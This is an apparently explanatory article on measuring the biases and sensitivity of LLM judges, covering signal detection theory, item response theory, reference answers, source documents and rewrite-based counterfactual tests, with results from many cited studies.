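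Even Llama picked the better answer in every comparison at a gap of five requirements, so position does not always override quality. Position seems to decide the outcome mainly when the judge sees little difference in the content, much as a citation has more influence when a judge knows less. A preference for a position is a distortion by definition, but its measured size partly depends on the judge's ability. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), swapping two passages reversed the judges' preference in roughly 24% to 45% of pairs, and more often when the passages were closer in relevance. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for ranking systems.

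Figures from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. When *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did not allow ties, the steadiest of four judges picked the same position in both orders for 24% of pairs, and the least steady did so for 53%. Forcing a choice probably raises such figures, because a judge that would otherwise call a tie has to pick one answer.

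Averages can hide position effects that point in opposite directions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on comparisons of political statements. In one of its studies, the average position effect was only 0.003 on the probability scale, but swapping the order still changed 8.5% of the winners. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4%, so chance does not explain most of those reversals. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found a modest average preference for the first answer, but only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports position biases from 0.002 to 0.192 for 21 judges. It measures bias as the distance between the first answer's overall win rate and one half, so a value near zero may hide reversals that cancel out.

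### Sensitivity and threshold

Judges often approve or reject one answer at a time. Their accuracy then depends on how well they separate good answers from bad ones (sensitivity) and on how much evidence they require before they approve (the threshold). Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, measures these separately. Let H be the share of good answers that the judge approves and F the share of bad answers that it approves. Then

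d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The formulas rest on a model in which each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence of quality, and the amount follows one bell curve for good answers and another, equally wide, for bad ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres, and a negative c means that the judge is lenient.

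Suppose judge A approves 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones:

d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

c = −½ (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77

Judge B approves 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones:

d′ = 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05 (before rounding)

c = −½ (0.52 − 0.52) = 0

A and B separate good answers from bad about equally well, but B looks more capable because, when half of the answers are good, it is right 70% of the time and A 65%. If A's threshold moved to the midpoint, A would approve about 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, just like B. Which judge is more accurate also depends on the share of good answers. If 90% are good, A is right 85% of the time and B still 70%.

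*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, found judges like A. It tested 14 models on feedback about 366 faulty Python programs written by students. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. A judge exactly at those two limits would have a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, which gives a d′ of 1.07 and a c of −0.45. Gemini was therefore stricter than the hypothetical judge but about as good at telling valid feedback from invalid.

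Thresholds matter most for borderline cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, which averaged 96.5% accuracy. On the borderline items, GPT-5.5 gave no lenient verdicts, while all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's verdicts were lenient. Longer, more detailed prompts lowered the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3% to 52.4%.

The same formulas work for pairwise comparison. H becomes the share of pairs with a better first answer in which the judge picks the first, and F becomes the share of pairs with a better second answer in which it still picks the first. Then c measures the judge's lean towards the first or second position. The tester divides d′ by √2 to make it comparable with the d′ from single-answer verdicts.

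With a ladder of quality gaps, the tester can fit a curve instead. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, did this for 44 open models that had to say whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule gave each case an evidence score from −3 to +3, with "yes" correct above zero. They fitted

P(yes | evidence) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(evidence − τ)))

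The slope a measures sensitivity, and the threshold τ is the score at which the curve crosses one half. Plotting the raw rates is also useful. In this experiment, the models responded to whether a tool would help or harm but not to how much, so the true pattern looked more like a step than a smooth curve. Nine of the 21 models with well-estimated thresholds never reached a 50% rate of "yes", so their τ came only from the fitted curve.

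An apparent threshold may also reflect a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the question, for instance asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A preference for "no" makes a model look more cautious under the original wording and less cautious under the reversed one, while a real reluctance to act shows up under both. For 4 of 16 models, the preference for "no" explained most of the apparent caution. A tester can check a judge the same way by asking whether an answer is acceptable and, separately, whether it should be rejected.

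### The same two numbers with and without a cue

To measure the effect of a cue, the tester computes d′ and c on a set of good and bad answers, adds the cue to all of them, and recomputes both. Suppose judge B approves 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and adding citations raises those rates to 90% and 60%. Its d′ barely changes, from 1.05 to 1.03, while c falls from 0 to −0.77. The citations made the judge more lenient without making it much worse at telling good answers from bad.

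The tester has to add the cue to both good and bad answers. If only the bad ones get citations, H stays at 70% and F rises to 60%. d′ then drops to 0.27, which makes the judge look as if it has lost most of its ability, even though the citations only lowered its threshold.

| Without the cue | With the cue | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low d′ | Little change in d′ or c | A capability failure or missing evidence, not the cue |
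| High d′ | Similar d′, different c | A distortion that shifts the threshold |
| High d′ | Lower d′ | The cue interferes with the assessment, affects some answers more than others, or has changed their quality |
| Low d′ | Similar d′, different c | A weak judge that the cue also sways |

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that exposed the problem. The cue was an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. As this account went from absent to detailed but partly false, accuracy fell from .80 to .70.

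The judges still rejected almost every flawed recommendation when given the account, and their d′ was 2.42 without it and 2.68 with the most elaborate version. But their approval of correct recommendations fell from 61% to 40%, and c, with approval as the response, rose from 0.94 to 1.58. (Chen and colleagues count rejection as the response, so their signs are reversed.) Most of the change came from three open-weight models, while the results for two versions of Claude Opus barely changed.

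Part of the strictness came from missing evidence, since the reviews did not name the restaurants they described. The judges cited this problem in about 60% of their wrongful rejections. Labelling the reviews reduced these rejections, but in the three open-weight models they still rose as the account became more elaborate, which looks like a distortion. For Gemma 3 27B, they rose from 5% to 30%.

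The stable d′ is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges caught nearly all the errors. Each combination of judge, account and labelling had 57 verdicts on flawed recommendations. With the correction that Chen and colleagues use for rates near 100%, missing one error instead of none lowers d′ by about 0.44. Harder errors would have better tested whether the accounts affected sensitivity.

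The assumption of equally wide bell curves can also fail. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, studied three small models answering factual questions. The slopes that should equal 1 under this assumption ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, changing only the threshold so that F rises from 30% to 60% would lower the calculated d′ by about 0.31. A tester can avoid relying on one point by asking for confidence ratings, calculating H and F at several cut-offs and comparing the whole curves. With a reward model, the tester can use its scores instead of asking for ratings. Cacioli also found that temperature affected both sensitivity and threshold, so it should stay the same with and without the cue.

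### Item response theory and reliability statistics

All these calculations need an answer key. Some statistics from educational testing don't, which makes them attractive when labels are expensive. Item response theory estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions together, from the pattern of scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges. The texts or images under assessment take the place of students. Four versions of the judge's prompt take the place of exam questions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. The chance that an item receives a score of at least k is

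P(score ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where θ is the item's estimated quality, α is how sharply scores respond to it, and βₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not. The parameters α and βₖ resemble sensitivity and a set of thresholds, and each prompt version has its own. Choi and colleagues then calculate how much the measurements vary between prompts, and a reliability:

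ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

Comparing a judge's scores across different prompts can show that the judge is fragile. For the fluency of summaries, the measure of variation between prompts was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, against a recommended maximum of 0.10. None of the seven judges met the standards for both consistency and reliability on every criterion.

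But θ comes from the judge's own scores, so it measures whatever the judge consistently rewards. A judge that graded entirely by length could have an excellent ρ. The same judges reached reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96 on images, where their scores barely correlated with human ratings.

Low reliability is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either the judge or the answers being judged. Choi and colleagues set the acceptable minimum at 0.7 and say lower values suggest that the model is basically unfit for judging. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability also depends on how much the assessed answers differ. On the understandability of chat replies, all seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even a good judge could have had low reliability because the replies differed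 so little.

Zhu demonstrates the problem with an older statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which measures how consistently the lines of a yes-or-no checklist rank a set of answers:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of checklist lines, pⱼ is the share of answers that satisfy line j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked constructed science answers against ten-line checklists, and its verdicts on 180 of them were usable. The coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free answer key. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so that figure can't be read as the judge's reliability. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

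KR-20 still helps to check whether the checklist ranks answers consistently, and item response theory helps to find prompts that make a judge unstable, but neither can establish that the judge recognises quality. Using the answer key, Zhu found that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points absent from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was a capable judge with a lenient threshold.

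## Finding out what the judge lacks by supplying it

A low d′ with no cue present means the judge lacks something, but it doesn't show what. The judge may lack the knowledge to answer the question, or it may be able to work the answer out but fail to do so while grading. Its prompt may omit a document or specify the wrong property to grade. A tester can fix one of these possible problems at a time, keep everything else the same, and see which fix restores accuracy. The tester should leave the suspected cue out of these tests, because supplying a reference answer, for example, may also change how strongly the cue sways the judge.

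### A correct reference answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI judge that can't answer a question can still grade answers to it without an answer key. The researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Forty were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the test set of Zheng and colleagues, and 160 were new questions on business and finance. Three analysts with access to a solution marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

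Five of the six models also acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge had to pick the correct answer from a correct and an incorrect one. It saw each pair in both orders, and a change of choice counted as a tie. The judge had no reference answer, its own earlier answer to the question, or a reference written by a person. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is agreement with the human labels beyond what chance would produce:

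κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the judges had also answered the questions themselves, the results can be split by whether the judge had got the question right:

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | .51 | .78 | .86 |
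| GPT-4o | Wrong | .28 | .14 | .80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | .48 | .74 | .91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | .27 | .19 | .80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | .12 | .45 | .53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | .16 | .09 | .52 |

The split alone would be weak evidence of missing knowledge, because questions that a model gets wrong tend to be hard, and their answers may be hard to judge for other reasons too. Adding the human reference is a better test because it changes the prompt while the questions stay the same. The reference raised GPT-4o from .28 to .80 on the questions it had got wrong, almost to the level it reached on the others. GPT-4o could therefore compare answers well but had lacked the right one to compare with. Qwen stayed near .5 even with the reference, whether or not it had known the answer, so something besides missing knowledge was limiting its performance.

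In single-answer grading, Qwen given human references agreed with the analysts more (.63) than the much stronger GPT-4o given its own references (.52). In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o agreed with them more (.64, against .56 for Qwen).

The reference has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was .69 when the judge was given a human reference and .61 when it was given GPT-4o's own verified answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was .50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question, .46 with no reference, and .21 with a reference edited to be wrong. The unrelated reference works as a placebo, and its small effect suggests that the gain came from the content of the correct references. Published references can also be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references that came with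 the MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

A reference also makes the task easier, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even small models do this better than expensive frontier models grade without the correct answer. Matching still requires some language ability. When Krumdick and colleagues picked the answer whose text was most similar to the reference, the best of six similarity measures reached .38, while the weakest judge with a reference reached .50. But a judge that succeeds with a reference has only shown that it can recognise the right answer in different words. It might still be unable to check an unfamiliar argument for the same conclusion.

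### Letting the judge solve the task first

A judge that can solve a problem may not do so reliably while grading, as GPT-4 showed with the price of the books. A tester can check for this by asking the judge the question in a separate call, without any candidate answers, and then giving it its own solution as a reference when it grades. On the questions the judges had answered correctly, this raised GPT-4o's score in the pairwise test from .51 to .78 and Llama's from .48 to .74. The judges could already reason in writing before every verdict, so the gain probably didn't come just from having more room to reason. Working out the solution before seeing anyone else's may have helped.

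When the judge's own solution was wrong, using it as a reference did not help. GPT-4o's agreement went from .28 to .14, though the uncertainty is too large to be sure that it fell. Average agreement over all questions still rose from .47 to .64, which hides this result. A tester should check the judge's solutions against the answer key and look separately at the questions it solved correctly and those it got wrong.

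The benefit also depends on the format. In single-answer grading, on questions the judge had answered correctly, GPT-4o rose only from .46 to .52, and Llama fell from .62 to .54. Using the judge's own solution as the reference can also increase self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly approved their own answers more often than those of other models, and that self-written references made this worse. Having the judge solve the question first can therefore reduce one kind of error while adding a distortion.

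*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found only a weak correlation between models' ability to answer questions and their ability to judge, so answering ability alone is a weak basis for choosing a judge. Giving the judges their own answers as references increased the correlation by 0.35 on average. This is compatible with the results of Krumdick and colleagues, because a judge may do better on the questions it can answer than on those it can't, even if the best model at answering isn't the best at judging. The higher correlation doesn't mean that every judge improved, and a judge that relies on its own answers will also repeat their mistakes.

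### When the judge overrules the reference

A correct reference can fail to help because the judge doesn't follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. Each judge graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The task was to grade against the reference provided, so the answer naming Lehmann counted as correct whenever the reference named him.

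On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that graded entirely from its own knowledge would score close to zero. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the replacement reference, which the judges often rejected despite the match.

Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of dataset and replacement type. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random replacements, compared with 49.3 for the version that doesn't. The problem may therefore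 be small in recent reasoning models, although Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not escape it. It could still easily mislead someone who tests an older or cheaper judge.

In these tests the judge was usually right about the facts and the reference was wrong. Overruling a false reference can even be useful, and Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges do it and reach the right verdict. A tester who supplies a correct reference to a mistaken judge needs to know what happens in the reverse case, when the reference is right and the judge is wrong. One of Lee and colleagues' experiments happens to cover this. They took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the replacement reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with both. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees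 with them, but the judges did about as well with the original reference, which contradicted their answer. Perhaps they were less sure of their answers to these questions and so more willing to follow the reference.

If a correct reference does not improve a judge's verdicts, a useful next test is to have the judge grade a reworded copy of that reference. A judge that rejects the copy is either ignoring the reference or unable to recognise a match. If it accepts copies of references that agree with its own answers but rejects copies of those that contradict them, it is probably relying on its own answers instead of the references.

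### Source material

When Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on claims about documents, even the worst judge with the source document had higher balanced accuracy than the best judge without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. The source mainly prevented false alarms, which fell from 43% to 15% of the claims that the document supported.

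A source and a reference answer are not interchangeable. Kumar and colleagues also had a judge look for errors in news summaries. They gave it the original article, a correct summary written by a person, both, or neither:

| Supplied to the judge | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | .565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | .552 |
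| Article | 84% | 31% | .769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | .618 |

Without the article, the judge caught most errors because it flagged almost every sentence. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer faulty sentences and far fewer correct ones. Its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.6 to 1.5, so it had become better at telling faulty sentences from correct ones, not just more lenient. Adding the reference summary to the article reduced d′ to about 1.0. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated sentences as unsupported if the reference summary didn't include their content, although a good summary can include different facts from the same article.

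For questions with a single correct answer, the reference worked better than the source. On one such set, balanced accuracy was .645 when the judge saw only the question and the answer, .852 when it also saw the source, and .919 when it saw the reference instead. Part of this advantage is trivial, since a correct answer matches the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

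*Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) tested six older or smaller models in seven languages and also found that references can do harm. Reference answers made the models' evaluations worse in 40 of the 42 model-language combinations. A tester who sees no gain from a reference should therefore check whether the task has only one acceptable answer before concluding that the judge is incapable.

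Even the question can mislead the judge, as an unreliable reference can. On the same single-answer set, balanced accuracy rose by .145 when Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the answer, without the question. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. The researchers think the question may have prompted the judge to produce its own answer and grade against that. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

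A test that supplies source material also needs a placebo. On questions answered from retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues replaced the real source with one of similar length from another item with the same kind of task. The judge found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the real source, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. Someone who counted only the errors found would have concluded that even an irrelevant document helps.

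If the right source brings little improvement, the judge may have trouble using it. On summaries of long documents, supplying the source raised balanced accuracy only from .689 to .700, and Kumar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the documents' length. On the questions with retrieved passages, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall that the full source gave. Supplying a short extract is therefore a useful next test. If the extract helps when the full document does not, the judge can use the evidence but probably has trouble finding it.

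### A more exact question

Sometimes a judge has the knowledge and evidence it needs, but the prompt is about something else. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) gives the example of a family whose application for public housing is rejected. The family has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. An AI model correctly explains that the assets exceed the limit, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be rejected again because of the home.

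Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs to calculate exactly whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse a decision. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations written by 20 models on whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall.

The results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that could work higher than a randomly chosen one that could not, with ties counting as half. A value of .5 is no better than guessing.

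| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on it work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | .62 | .97 | .95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .57 | .92 | .93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | .56 | .67 | .84 |

The judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for having true reasons. This was not necessarily a mistake, since an explanation can be true and still leave the family without a home. GPT-6 Luna could tell which explanations would work, but the question about truth did not ask it to. A change in leniency is unlikely to account for the improvement, because AUROC depends on the order of the ratings and not on where the judge draws the line. (Leniency can still matter somewhat if it pushes many ratings into a tie at the top of the scale.)

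The question should be about the property the tester cares about, but more specific wording doesn't ensure this by itself. "Are the reasons true?" is more specific than "How good is the explanation?", but it did worse at identifying explanations that work.

The three ratings came from a single prompt, so one question may have influenced the next. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna each question in a separate call, on 700 of the same explanations, the question about acting on the advice still reached .97. The quality rating fell from .94 to .89, so asking the more useful question first had improved it. Testers comparing wordings should use separate calls.

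Changing the question raised Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC to only .67. The model may be unable to work out how several rules interact, or it may need more time to reason. Arunkumar also had Qwen and three other open models write explanations. In cases with several possible reasons for rejection, the models wrote explanations that could work 40% to 77% of the time without extended reasoning and 89% to 99% of the time with it. Letting Qwen reason at length before it judges would therefore be a sensible next test.

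### Detections that return with false alarms

An intervention can also restore correct verdicts by changing the judge's method. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied judges that check whether an answer cites an outdated document. They used 48 pairs of internet standards in which the newer document had replaced the older one, and 48 decoy pairs in which the newer document had updated the older one but left it in force. An answer was wrong if it cited a replaced document, but right if it cited the older document in a decoy pair.

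The judges always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some tests they also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. This is little evidence that they can detect a replacement by reading, because a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 of the replaced documents as in force. In a further version, they added a warning that the record was incomplete. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught, and how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged:

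| Judge | Texts only | With incomplete record | With incomplete record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 caught, 8 false alarms | 9 caught, 0 false alarms | 23 caught, 8 false alarms |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 caught, 6 false alarms | 1 caught, 0 false alarms | 22 caught, 6 false alarms |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 caught, 9 false alarms | 9 caught, 4 false alarms | 17 caught, 7 false alarms |
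| Gemma 4 26B | 13 caught, 6 false alarms | 0 caught, 0 false alarms | 5 caught, 1 false alarm |

The first column shows that Gemini could already do the task from the texts. The incomplete record stopped it from using that ability, and the warning mostly undid this. A tester who looked only at Gemini's rise from 1 to 22 could wrongly conclude that the warning had given it a new ability. The false alarms also came back, so the judges seem to have switched from following the record to comparing the texts. The gains were statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not for Claude or Gemma.

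A judge that properly weighed the record against the texts could have reason to flag more decoys after the warning, contrary to what Shah and colleagues argue. The warning makes an "in force" entry less trustworthy for every document, including the decoys. If the record omits half of all replacements, such an entry should only halve the odds that a document has been replaced, so a careful judge might well return to nearly the same verdicts it gave from the texts alone. On either account, though, the warning did not make the judges better at telling replacements from updates than they were without the record.

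Some of the false alarms are also debatable. All four judges flagged a decoy in which the newer document introduced a new version of a protocol. The older document was still officially in force, but someone who asks which document specifies the protocol might reasonably want the newer one.

### From restored accuracy to a likely cause

A correct reference answer can improve verdicts whether the judge lacked knowledge, reasoning or evidence, because it supplies the result of all three. Trying the other changes first therefore gives a more precise diagnosis.

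If only the reference helps, the tester can separate missing knowledge from weak reasoning by supplying the relevant fact without the solution. One of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions is about a two-year, $21,000 telephone lease that starts in April. An accounting rule lets the company spread the cost evenly, so the expense for the nine months to December is $21,000 × 9/24 = $7,875. If the judge grades answers correctly once it has the rule, it probably didn't know the rule. If it still fails but succeeds with the worked solution, it probably couldn't apply the rule.

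| What restores accuracy | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The source, but not an unrelated document | Missing evidence | Whether false alarms fall or stay low as the judge finds more errors |
| A short extract, but not the full source | Difficulty finding the evidence | Whether the extract gives away the verdict |
| A more exact question | An ability that the original question didn't call on | Whether the gain remains when each question has its own call |
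| The judge's own solution, written beforehand | An ability to solve the task that the judge doesn't use while grading | Whether the gain occurs on the questions it solved correctly |
| A relevant fact without the solution | Missing knowledge | Whether an irrelevant fact has the same effect |
| Only a correct reference answer | Inability to work out the answer | Whether the judge can do more than match the wording |
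| A warning or new instruction, with more false alarms | A change of method or threshold | Whether d′ exceeds its value before the problem arose |
| None of these | Weak comparison of answers, a reference the judge overrules, or a faulty answer key | Whether the judge accepts a reworded copy of the reference |

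## Building pairs that differ only in the suspected cue

Once the tester knows what the judge can do without the cue, they can measure the cue's effect with counterfactual pairs. These are easy to make if the cue is a sentence in the prompt, but much harder if it is length or tone, because a rewrite that changes either one usually changes something else too.

JudgeBiasBench, a collection of test items by Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 cues. The set for each cue began with 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers. For every cue except length, Zhou and colleagues used only pairs whose worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. Otherwise, a judge that favours long answers might fail an item meant to test its response to citations. The limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the worse answer can still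 be much longer.

### Four ways to introduce a cue

Seven of the cues, including length, citations and confident tone, require rewriting the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, weakened or removed the cue in the better answer and added it to the worse one, under instructions to change nothing else. Changing both answers makes the test strong, but if the verdict flips, it isn't clear which change was responsible.

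Two cues are added to the judging prompt, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. One is a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. The other is the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it", placed between the answers so that the second, worse one looks like a correction of the first.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test of this kind. The judges could run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The cue was a single sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found either that some requirements were unmet or that all were met. Each judge assessed each item three times without the cue and three times with it, and the majority verdict in each condition counted. The cue always contradicted the uncued verdict, so it pushed some judgments towards failure and others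 towards success. Testing only one direction could mislead, because a judge that becomes stricter whenever the prompt mentions a review would look immune to favourable reviews.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the cue changed 18% of the correct verdicts to wrong ones and 30% of the wrong verdicts to correct ones. The corrections are weak evidence of good judgment, because a cue that contradicts a wrong verdict is true, so a judge that always followed the cue would also correct the error.

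Since the cue always points away from the first verdict, any chance reversal that survives the majority vote looks like an effect of the cue. Three more uncued runs would show how many verdicts change without it. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would show whether extra text alone changes verdicts. Brown and colleagues used such a placebo in a related experiment, where the judge had to mark the types of error in a failed attempt. A note that named a reviewer but contained no claim had about the same effect as the placebo.

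The third method is to change the order of the answers. JudgeBiasBench puts the better answer first in the original and second in the altered version. This detects a bias towards the first position but not one towards the second. A judge biased towards the second position does badly on the originals and improves after the swap, so few of its correct verdicts flip and it looks robust. A bias towards the first position inflates accuracy on the originals. This may be why Qwen3-8B got 86.4% of these originals right but only 66.4% in the majority-opinion set, which comes from the same dataset and apparently has no fixed order.

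To test for gender and race bias, Zhou and colleagues put an identity statement such as "I am a woman" before the better answer and checked whether judges switched to the worse one. Such a statement is odd in an answer about decimals, and a judge might mark the answer down whatever identity it mentions. Comparing two identities in the same wording would avoid this problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) does this with labels that describe each answer's supposed author or source. The labels differ only in this description, and every pair appears twice, with the labels swapped. *The Silent Judge* (2025) does the same with dates. On factual questions, swapping the labels 1950 and 2025 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points towards the supposedly newer answer.

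Zhou and colleagues tested reward models only on the nine cues that change an answer's text. In case an edit had changed which answer was better, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the edited pairs and discarded those where it disagreed with the original human label. This left between 291 pairs (for length) and 397 (for sentiment) per cue. The other three sets, whose answers had not changed, kept all 500 pairs.

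### What a rewriter leaves behind

A model asked to change one feature of a text often corrects other things too. Reber and colleagues saw this in an experiment with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that an initial vowel became a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the first letter with the effect of the typos.

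Comparing two rewrites can isolate a cue better than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting can also fix typos. A reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos. This version began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again, with "It was great to see", and the score was still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of starting with a vowel, which is zero, while comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowers the score by 2 points.

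This second rewrite is the central idea of RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. The procedure has five steps:

1. Label each answer by whether it has the cue.
2. Ask a language model to add the cue if it is absent, or remove it if it is present, and to change nothing else.
3. Ask the model to reverse that change in its own rewrite.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the cue from the score of the one with it.
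5. Average the differences.

Let R be the score, Re(y, 1) a rewrite of answer y with the cue, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite without it. For an answer that originally lacked the cue, the difference is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and for an answer that originally had it,

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Neither formula uses the original's score. The first group's average estimates the effect of adding the cue to answers that lack it, and the second group's estimates what the cue contributes to answers that have it. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by group size. If the judge compares answers, the tester can show it both rewrites.

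When Reber and colleagues introduced more misspellings, the estimate from single rewrites fell further below zero, but the estimate from RATE, which rewrites each text twice, did not. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

### When the traces don't cancel

RATE's estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter leaves the same kind of traces whether it adds or removes the cue. This assumption may often be false. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality of direct rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one. If a removal leaves part of the cue behind, RATE will understate the cue's effect. If the removal damages the rest of the answer, RATE will count that damage as part of the effect. A more elaborate rewriting method in the same paper narrowed the gap, with ratings of 9.60 for additions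 and 9.32 for removals.

The second rewrite must also add no traces beyond those left by the first. Suppose each rewrite makes the text a little blander. The twice-rewritten version has the cue only if the original did, so the extra blandness causes errors of opposite sign for originals with and without the cue. These errors tend to cancel in the overall average if the two groups are equally large, but not in the separate estimates for adding and removing the cue. A large gap between those estimates may be real, but it is also a reason to check for accumulated changes.

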